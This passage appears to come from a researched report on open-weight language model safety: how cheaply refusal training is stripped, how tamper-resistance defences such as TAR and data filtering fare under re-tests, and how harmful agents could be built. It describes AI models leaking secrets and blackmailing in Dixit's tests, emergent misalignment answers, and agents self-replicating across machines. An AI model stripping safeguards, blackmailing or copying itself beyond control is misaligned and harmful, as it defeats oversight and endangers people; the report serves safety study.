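If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the safety set, the same disturbance affects the safety behaviour about 10,000 times as much as the behaviour learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the weaker spring stretches much further.

The theory could explain why people sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes a 2023 finding that even fine-tuning on harmless data can do this. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork may end up with one that refuses harmful requests less often.

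Ji and colleagues tested the idea on fairly small models. In all 27 comparisons, returning a model to an earlier stage of its fine-tuning was easier than moving it forward, though sometimes only slightly. They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe examples started out safest but lost that safety fastest. This effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

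The formula describes an idealised case in which a model is trained on all the data together, whereas developers pretrain first and add safety training afterwards. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to assume a particular statistical pattern in the data and couldn't afford to test the theory across a model's whole development.

These explanations fit together reasonably well. A small set of examples can't reshape everything a model does, so training produces a simple change that works, a signal that makes the model begin its answer with a refusal. Nobody has proved this combined account. But if it's right, removing the refusals should leave the model's knowledge almost untouched, and researchers have tested this.

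### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. They measured the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that each model answered correctly and the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with. They multiplied the two to estimate the model's effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference between this estimate with the model's safeguards and without them.

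Removing the safeguards had no significant effect on *a*, but it raised *c* from less than 5% in most models to as much as 95%. If *c*′ is the compliance rate afterwards, the gap is therefore approximately

*a* · (*c*′ − *c*).

The gap grows with model size because accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If compliance went from 5% to 95% for both models, the gap would be 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest.

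This probably understates the growth, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the models guess at random on questions they can't answer, the smallest can answer about 40% without guessing and the largest about 80%. The gap then doubles, from 0.36 to 0.72.

With safeguards in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 on dangerous capability, whatever their size. A developer that tests models only with their safeguards could conclude that a much larger version is no more dangerous than a small one, even though the larger one is considerably more dangerous when the safeguards are removed from both.

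The estimate is only a rough proxy. The multiple-choice questions are harmless, and answering them correctly doesn't show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but two model families are too few to show that it holds for all models.

### What removal costs

For years, researchers have been finding cheaper ways to remove safeguards. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed them from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A year later, in *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed them from Llama 3 70B for less than $2.50, in 45 minutes on one processor. According to Volkov, this took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. By contrast, Meta employed hundreds of people to assess its models' answers during safety training.

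Training a model takes far more resources than removing its refusals. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, nearly 3 million times what Volkov needed to undo the refusals of a somewhat smaller model. The gap in dollars is similar, though estimates of training costs vary widely. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites under $6 million for DeepSeek-R1, though US agencies dispute figures of this kind, and about $100 million for the leading models of early 2024. For 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives hundreds of millions of dollars, while *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts a single leading training run at about $1.5 billion.

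| Model | Training cost | Multiple of a $200 removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | under $6 million | up to 30,000 |
| Leading models, early 2024 | about $100 million | 500,000 |
| Leading models, 2026, lower estimate | hundreds of millions | 1 million or more |
| Leading models, 2026, higher estimate | about $1.5 billion | 7.5 million |

The table compares the cost of removing safety training from a mid-sized model with the cost of training much larger ones. Removing it from a very large model would cost more, but even if it cost a hundred times as much, or $20,000, that would be 0.02% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

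Removal also takes less skill than it used to. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free software tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, republished in The Irish Times, 2026). The altered model then answered a question about the lethal dose of ricin. The tool's creator said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, and that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models.

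The Financial Times worked with Alice, a company that sells AI safety services and had already run its own test. According to Orr (2026), *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, Alice gave six models 110 dangerous requests before and after their safety training was removed. The original models consistently refused, while the altered versions complied with 96–100% of the requests. Nvidia's Nemotron went from refusing every request to refusing none, and Orr concluded that stronger safety training at the start seemed to make no difference. These figures measure compliance, not whether the answers would have worked.

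### Tests on 21 models

A more demanding study, *TamperBench* by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), made headlines in August 2026. The University of Waterloo announced in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that researchers could tamper with all 21 of the popular open-weight models they had tested. The paper shows that the sample was narrower than this suggests. None of the models had more than 8 billion weights, several were base models, and five were versions of the same Llama model that other researchers had tried to harden against tampering.

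Hossain and colleagues used a stricter method than counting refusals. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly the answers complied. They counted an attempt only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. This condition excludes cases where careless tampering produces a model that answers everything but has little knowledge left. In one such case, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the test.

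Even under that condition, every model had a harmfulness score above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no harder to tamper with. After one type of tampering, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, while the version with 8 billion weights scored 0.83.

The results are mixed on whether more thoroughly trained models revert faster. In the Llama 3 family, the finished chat models became somewhat more harmful after tampering than the base models did, mainly because their answers were better. In the Qwen3 family, the finished models became somewhat less harmful than the base models. These differences were small compared with the overall effect of tampering, so more of the usual training doesn't seem to protect much against someone who has the weights.

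### Leaving safeguards out

Developers can also save money by skipping refusal training altogether. This affects more people than removing safeguards later, because every user gets a model without them, not only the people who use an altered copy.

Releasing open-weight models without safety training used to be normal. Volkov wrote in 2024 that most had no safety fine-tuning at all, and named an early model from the French company Mistral as an example. It is also common for developers to leave out only part of the safety training. A later Mistral chat model scored 0.64 on Hossain and colleagues' scale of harmfulness before any tampering. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) finds that models differ in how well they resist a user who keeps pressing over several messages, with more balanced results for safety-oriented designs such as Google's Gemma 3.

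Developers also differ in what they test before release and how much of that testing they publish. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the public record in July 2025 and found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Özcan and colleagues noted the same month that Meta had published no assessment of its newest models against its own safety framework, though the framework didn't commit it to doing so. OpenAI, by contrast, tested gpt-oss before release by fine-tuning it for harm.

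| Developer | What it had disclosed about safety testing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Results of tests on a version fine-tuned for biological and cyber harm |
| Google (Gemma) | Says it runs "rigorous internal safety evaluations" before launch |
| Meta (Llama) | Says it tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without methods or results |
| Alibaba (Qwen 2.5) | A brief test covering crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
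| Mistral | A framework for filtering users' requests, without further tests of dangerous capabilities |
| DeepSeek (R1) | No safety tests by July 2025 |

The entries for Meta, Alibaba and Mistral also date from mid-2025, and practice may have changed since. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times in May 2026 that the company assesses its open models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient protections. Outsiders can't easily check such statements. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy West Point, notes that hundreds of public benchmarks compare what models can do, while developers measure safety privately, by their own standards, and don't have to publish the results.

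Unless someone tests a copy of the model with its refusals removed, neither the developer nor the public knows what the model can do for people who remove them. A developer may test carefully without publishing anything, and may still release a model whose refusals others can remove.

### What refusals still do

Refusals can stop people who ask a dangerous question on impulse and don't look for another way to get an answer. Most of the unaltered Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, so they would usually refuse a casual user. None of these studies measured how many people give up after a refusal. That number is probably falling, because easy tools and ready-made copies without safeguards have lowered the effort required to get an answer. Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing safeguards used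 to take someone more informed and persistent but is now much easier for the average person.

Removing safety training can also make a model worse. Dombrowski and colleagues had another AI model rate answers to harmless trivia questions, and the models they had fine-tuned to remove safety training typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals. This loss did not show up on multiple-choice tests. It could matter to a novice, who may be unable to tell a confident wrong answer from a right one. But the loss was smaller in larger models, and suppressing the refusal signal instead of fine-tuning caused almost none.

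## Whether safeguards can survive tampering

Ordinary refusal training barely changes what a model knows, so researchers have looked for safeguards that are harder to undo. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, the realistic aim is to make removing one take nearly as much work as building the dangerous capability from scratch.

### A ratio for tamper resistance

Let *R* be the cost of removing a safeguard and *B* the cost of building an equally capable model without one. Tamper resistance can then be expressed as

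*r* = *R* / *B*.

Suppose a model cost $100 million to train. If someone can remove its safeguards for $200, the ratio of removal cost to training cost, *r*, is 0.0002%, and almost anyone can get a stripped copy. If removal costs $50 million, *r* is 50%, and the few groups that could pay might as well train their own model. If *r* is 1%, removal costs $1 million. That would stop nearly all individuals, but a government or a rich criminal group could still pay, and any of them might release the stripped model publicly.

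In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker would not spend a significant fraction of the computing used in pretraining, because with that much the attacker could train a model without safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the developer Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, similarly describes the goal of tamper resistance as making the removal of safeguards more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

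A high ratio gives less protection as training gets cheaper. If *B* falls from $100 million to $200,000, an attacker needs only $100,000 even at a ratio of 50%. A high ratio also gives little protection if an equally capable model without safeguards is already available.

Researchers rarely report *R* in dollars. They usually count fine-tuning steps or the tokens in the training examples. Each step is one small update to the weights after the model has seen a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on whether to measure tokens, steps, compute or effort, which makes results hard to compare.

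### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make a model resist fine-tuning by attacking it repeatedly during training. Their method, called TAR, works roughly like this:

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, they first trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to respond to hazardous text with random internal activity.
2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning a temporary copy on hazardous text for 64 steps.
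3. Measure how much of the knowledge the copy has recovered.
4. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would recover less, while keeping its behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.
5. Repeat with other attacks, for 750 rounds in total.

The training looks for weights that minimise

λ₁ · (average of *L*₁ over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ · *L*₂.

*L*₁ is low when the attacked copies still lack the knowledge, and *L*₂ is low when the model keeps its other abilities. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each goal counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1.

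The choice of *L*₁ mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the attacked copies to be as uncertain as possible about each next word, which held back the simulated attacks from beginning to end. Maximizing the attacked copy's errors, an obvious option, failed because the model learned to produce enormous errors during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack recovered and succeeded.

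They tested the result against up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured performance with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before the attacks | TAR after the attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
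| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Models with the four other defences tested on biosecurity all scored above 61% after the same attacks. But TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer competing with models that have no such defence. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version.

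### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

TAR is meant to block access to knowledge that the model already has. A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning such knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering biology that could help with weapons out of the pretraining text and then training models from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. The strictest version of the filter discarded all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to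 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues removed text on unwanted subjects from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights, which trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models showed no measurable loss of general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models still knew much less about those subjects than the unfiltered model did. Defences added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of those defences but had no effect on the filtered models.

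This was a large improvement, but the attack still used only 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the 550 billion used in training. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money.

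They think good training data may be the bigger obstacle. The harmless stand-in materials for their tests, including the benchmark questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. If collecting it cost an attacker $50,000, *r* for a $100 million model would still be only 0.05%, but many would-be attackers don't have $50,000 or the right expert. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for data would hold attackers back.

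### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract into the prompt, the filtered models answered well.

Data filtering combined with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using harmful passages supplied to them. But when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages, every combination of defences tested failed.

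It is uncertain how much this weakness helps a real attacker. If the facts are easy to find, the attacker could read them without a model. The danger is greater if the attacker has the right papers but can't understand or combine them alone. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field. Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, though they know of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, a model with a search tool but little knowledge of the field might still be less useful than a knowledgeable one.

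Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, but it works poorly for general tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests, because a model can pick these up almost anywhere. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a thorough filter could make the model useless for finding and fixing flaws. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also cite a test in which the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss proved ineffective, but it is hard to say why because developers publish so little about their filters.

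*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) is one of two newer studies suggesting that work on pretraining could achieve more. It covers specialised biological models with 35 million to 3 billion weights. Leaving viral proteins out of their training data made them worse at modelling such proteins without harming their performance on others, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. This is encouraging because developers usually publish such models openly.

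In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by training the model, at intervals during pretraining, to get worse at predicting an unwanted kind of text. They used medical papers as a harmless stand-in. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same gain applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, 0.055% would become about 1.1%. Nobody has shown that the gain carries over, and a 1-billion-weight model is tiny by current standards.

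### Repeating the tests

Some defences have looked strong in their inventors' tests but much weaker when other people attacked them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into noise. The paper mostly used the kinds of attack that the two defences were supposed to withstand.

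The original tests used the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each of three attacks on TAR five times. The published results fell within the range they saw, but each attack succeeded at least once, raising accuracy on the biosecurity questions above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. A determined attacker can keep trying, and an attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of working at least once in five attempts. An average over many attacks is also a poor measure of security, because the attacker will use whichever one works best.

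Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used a standard fine-tuning program instead of the one written for the original study. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions, the score expected from random guessing, but more than 45% when they changed the format of the questions and read its full answers. A later version fixed that weakness but too often refused to discuss harmless biology.

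RepNoise and TAR were meant to remove harmful knowledge from the model, but apparently left it in place. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions, and training on harmless text largely restored the TAR model's biosecurity score. Training on unrelated text should not bring back knowledge that has been removed. Filtered models had passed this kind of test, which is good evidence that filtering does something different.

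Qi and colleagues also found that TAR seemed to have worked against some attacks by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which could ruin the model before the attacker made progress. An attacker who avoided the instability recovered most of the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had designed TAR to resist an attack throughout, but much of its resistance seems to have come from those first steps.

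*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple, well-known attacks also defeat leading defences of this kind.

Qi and colleagues want researchers to make narrower claims about durable safeguards, though they don't conclude that the research is pointless. Safe manufacturers already make claims of this kind. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover an hour-long attack or a bigger drill, and buyers can plan accordingly.

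### Why ignorance doesn't guarantee resistance

Filtering had seemed to avoid these problems because the knowledge really was missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the idea that missing knowledge must be slow to acquire. Rosati had led the development of RepNoise, one of the defences that failed the re-tests.

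They give a very small example. Suppose a model has one weight, *a*, and receives an input *x* that is either +1 or −1. The right answer is *x* itself, and the model predicts *a* · *x*. If the developer releases the model with *a* = 0, it always predicts 0, so its output contains no information about the right answer. Its error is

½(*a* − 1)²,

and the slope of this error at *a* = 0 is −1. A single training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model is now always right. It knew nothing before the attack, yet it learned everything in one step, because its structure already suited the task.

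Real models are far more complicated, but the speed of learning can also vary between models that behave identically. Imagine that a model uses only the product of two weights. The pairs 2 × 3 and 12 × 0.5 both give 6, so nobody could tell them apart from the model's answers. If training adds 0.1 to the second weight, however, the first product becomes 6.2 and the second 7.2. Rosati and colleagues rescaled weights in O'Brien and colleagues' models on this principle. This took one quick pass through part of the file, with no extra data or training, and left the models' answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on the biosecurity test:

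| Model | Steps to 60% accuracy on training examples (median) | Final accuracy on training examples | Final accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the weights made the unfiltered model look at least as resistant as the filtered one, although the unfiltered model had lost no knowledge. Rescaling also removed most of the filtered model's apparent resistance. An attacker can rescale weights as easily as a developer can, so resistance that depends on their scale offers little protection.

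Rosati and colleagues call the earlier results "simply artifacts" of that scaling, but their experiment doesn't fully support this. They ran each attack only three times and stopped after 293 steps, while the original test ran for 10,000. Even after rescaling, the filtered model scored six points lower than the unfiltered one on new examples, though with three runs that gap could be chance. Elsewhere, they limit the conclusion to these runs and say that filtering can still be useful.

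The theoretical argument for filtering training data is stronger than the experimental evidence. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* justifies filtering by arguing that nobody can reactivate a capability a model never learned. That is true, but an attacker can instead teach the model the capability, and showing that it is absent doesn't establish how long it would take to teach.

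### What is still missing

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, as far as they knew, the best defences had withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning in independent tests. They found no standard procedure for such tests. Most studies consider only fine-tuning, although people can also alter a model by merging it with another, deleting parts of it or editing its internal activity. Defences trained against a narrow set of attacks may fail against others. Even a defence that resisted thousands of steps might add only minutes and tens of dollars to an attack.

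Developers also have little reason to adopt these methods, and it would be hard to persuade them to accept a safeguard that lowers a model's general ability by ten points. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten most downloaded open-weight language model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in a few sentences, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance.

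Under the framework, developers should assume that someone will tamper with the model, and should estimate the worst that could result from any kind of modification. It recommends wider uncertainty in estimates of the remaining risk than for closed models, because tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Where the risk is tolerable only with extra protection, it recommends restricted or gradual release over immediate publication of the weights. It still ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences available, but notes that researchers don't know which training content produces which abilities.

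Two other ideas are less developed. A developer could train a model so that dangerous abilities sit in separate modules, then leave those modules out of the published version. It could also encrypt the weights so that the model runs only on approved hardware. Researchers have demonstrated the modular approach only at small scale, and nobody has shown that encryption works for the largest models.

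### What would count as success

A convincing test would need a model good enough that people wanted to use it, with a safeguard that didn't noticeably reduce its other abilities. Independent attackers would know how the safeguard worked and could try any method as often as they liked, including rescaling the weights and supplying documents in the prompt. The safeguard would deserve to be called durable if their cheapest successful attack, including the cost of data, still cost something like 10% of what the model cost to train. The exact percentage is a matter of judgement, but existing defences are far below 10%.

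Ten percent of the training data for the models in *Deep Ignorance* is 55 billion tokens, about 180 times as many as the longest attack used. An attack of that length would take roughly 6,100 processor-hours at the speed of the original test and cost about $18,000 at $3 an hour, which a university could afford. Attacking a $100 million model on the same terms would cost up to $10 million, so researchers would probably have to test a series of smaller models and see whether the ratio holds steady or rises with size.

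Failed attacks on a safeguard can't prove that no better attack exists. A mathematical guarantee would be stronger, but Rosati and colleagues explain that it would have to limit how fast an attacker can make progress using any permitted method, and nobody has such a proof for a large language model. In the meantime, developers could publish a rating more like a safe's. It could state, for example, that an independent team with $10,000 and a month failed to remove the safeguard, and list the methods the team tried.

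## Harmful agents built on purpose from open-weight models

In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity and named it ChaosGPT. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step, carries out that step, for example by searching the web, and gives the model the result. ChaosGPT was a copy of AutoGPT, a free agent program, and used OpenAI's models. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but harmed nobody. In the thread *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's user forum, one member called it "a troll bot more than a hacker" and thought it would lose its memory whenever its owner switched off the laptop.

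ChaosGPT needed OpenAI's servers for every step, so OpenAI could have stopped it by closing one account. The developer of an open-weight model can't stop an agent this way when someone runs the model on their own machines. That person can keep the agent running for months and retrain the model to suit its goal. In 2023 these advantages would have made little difference, because open-weight models were too weak to do much with a harmful goal. By 2026 one of them, Kimi K3, could occasionally take over a simulated company network.

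### Three ways to build a harmful agent

A hostile builder with a model's weights could make any of these:

1. **An obedient agent.** A criminal gives it tasks, such as breaking into a particular company, and stays in charge.
2. **An agent with a destructive goal.** The builder sets the goal, as with ChaosGPT, and leaves the agent to work out the steps.
3. **A model with harmful dispositions.** The builder trains it until it tends to behave harmfully even when nobody asks it to.

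Alignment training is supposed to make a model act as its developer intends. It doesn't protect against an agent that obeys a criminal, because criminals also want a model that follows instructions reliably. Only the refusals get in their way, and removing them takes little effort. The same is true of an agent with a destructive goal. The developer is at a disadvantage because whoever builds the harmful agent trains the model last. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* that if people can keep training a released model, "there's no constraint that stops them from undoing a lot of that alignment".

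CTC Sentinel treats how readily a model complies with harmful requests as the critical variable in terrorist misuse, because developers can test and reduce this compliance between releases. Developers keep that control over a closed model, but anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can change how readily it complies.

Obedient agents are the most likely of the three, since most criminals want money and have no reason to give up control of their tools. But a few people might give up control out of malice, recklessness or curiosity. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* predicts more experiments like ChaosGPT, including agents that their operators release into financial markets or use for cyberattacks without safeguards. It criticises well-known AI scenarios for focusing on operators who basically want to preserve the international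 order.

### Training a model to behave badly

The best-known evidence that a little training can make a model broadly harmful came from an accident. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with unlabeled security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also generated praise for Nazis and claims that AIs should enslave humans. When a user complained about her husband, one suggested giving him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers first reported this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

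The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. The smaller GPT-4o mini was unaffected unless the researchers asked it for code. Researchers at Imperial College London later fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and tips on extreme sports, and according to Quanta Magazine these models gave malicious answers 40% of the time.

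A model can keep some refusals and still have harmful dispositions, or lose its refusals without becoming hostile. When Betley's team asked their model for a napalm recipe, it refused. But it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models they had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests.

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks emergent misalignment is not much help to someone who wants a hostile model. He pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI* that people with bad intentions can already fine-tune a model to misbehave however they like, and that emergent misalignment adds no dangerous capabilities. It also rarely happens by accident, since harmless training data almost never caused it. But he noted that someone who trains a model for hacking could unintentionally cause other kinds of misbehaviour. The model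 might then be too unreliable for a criminal who wanted an obedient tool.

The 2025 experiments mostly tested what models said, while *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested what an agent does. Dixit fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools. In some records, the agent did something harmful along the way, such as shutting down another agent's program. Dixit then put the model in fictional situations where it could leak confidential information or blackmail someone, and ran each test 1,000 times.

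| Training data | Leaked information | Blackmailed someone |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Existing public tool-use data | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| New records, harmless from the start | 15.5% | at most 0.3% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| The same records, harmful actions deleted | 24.6% | 2.6% |

Deleting the harmful actions made almost no difference to the leaking. Dixit concludes that the harmful tendency was spread through the whole record, possibly in the order of the steps or the choice of tools. If so, someone could publish training data that looks clean but makes other people's agents less trustworthy, though Dixit didn't test a deliberate attempt.

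The blackmail figures are too low and uncertain to support firm conclusions. None of the models schemed against their overseers in a separate set of tests, so the training produced a narrow change. Each of the main tests also used a single prompt, and different wording might have given different rates.

### Making a model as dangerous as possible

In 2025, OpenAI tested how much a hostile builder could add to the abilities of its open-weight model gpt-oss, using a method its researchers called malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how they trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. Both performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" level of danger. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have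 slightly increased what people could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than almost any criminal. But the result applies only to gpt-oss and the training methods of August 2025. Developers have since published much stronger open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, and someone building a harmful agent would start from one of those.

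### What a self-sustaining agent would need

A criminal who uses an obedient agent pays for the computers and restarts the program when it fails. An agent meant to outlast its builder would have to do both itself. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, analysed whether agents could survive and multiply without human control, which it called rogue replication. It found no decisive barrier, according to Longterm Wiki. It thought such agents might eventually do the work of millions of people.

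RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, breaks self-replication into four parts: getting resources, copying the model's weights out of storage, installing them on new machines and staying in operation for a long time. AISI found that none of the five leading models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. They could do many of the steps, but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights, because anyone can download them.

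METR considered fraud the agent's most likely source of income, particularly scams in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a company to send them money. The agent would have to earn more than its computers cost. A compressed version of GLM-5.2 needs at least six data-centre chips. If each rents for $3 an hour, one installation costs about $158,000 a year. Criminal groups earn far more than that, and one installation can run several agents at once. But an agent would have to compete with those groups, and it would need a way to receive and spend the money without a bank or the police noticing.

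An agent could get computing power by renting chips or taking over other people's. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built a prototype computer worm that takes them over. It breaks into machines, then runs an open-weight model on their graphics processors to work out how to infect more of them (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 467*). The researchers believe the prototype could help people prepare for such attacks (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*).

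Data centres are comparatively well guarded, so Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, experimented with small models and cheap household devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). They split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

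Criminals have already hijacked devices like these in large numbers, though not to run AI models. One network, Kimwolf, had more than two million. Zhou and Freeman estimated that two million boxes would provide about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is fewer than Moonshot recommends for running one copy of Kimi K3. An agent running on television boxes would therefore be hard to find but very weak.

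Progress has been fastest in agents' ability to copy themselves. In May 2026 the research group Palisade tested whether agents could break into a remote computer and start a working model on it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with about 6% for Anthropic's leading model a year earlier, according to Live in the Future. An agent using Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, copied itself from computer to computer through the United States, Canada, Finland and India. Each copy took about 50 minutes, as TokenFeed's *AI agents can now hack, spread and copy themselves fast* reports.

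*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade's paper, explains that in the experiments behind the 81% figure, the Claude and GPT agents installed a copy of an open-weight Qwen model, not of themselves. They had no access to their own weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica of oneself without human supervision. The Qwen agent met that definition, unlike the Claude agent.

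Zhou and Freeman's main test has the same limitation. They put GLM-5.2 on a simulated network and told it to spread a model to eight machines. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, but the model it spread had only 8 billion weights. Smaller models could complete individual steps but failed to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

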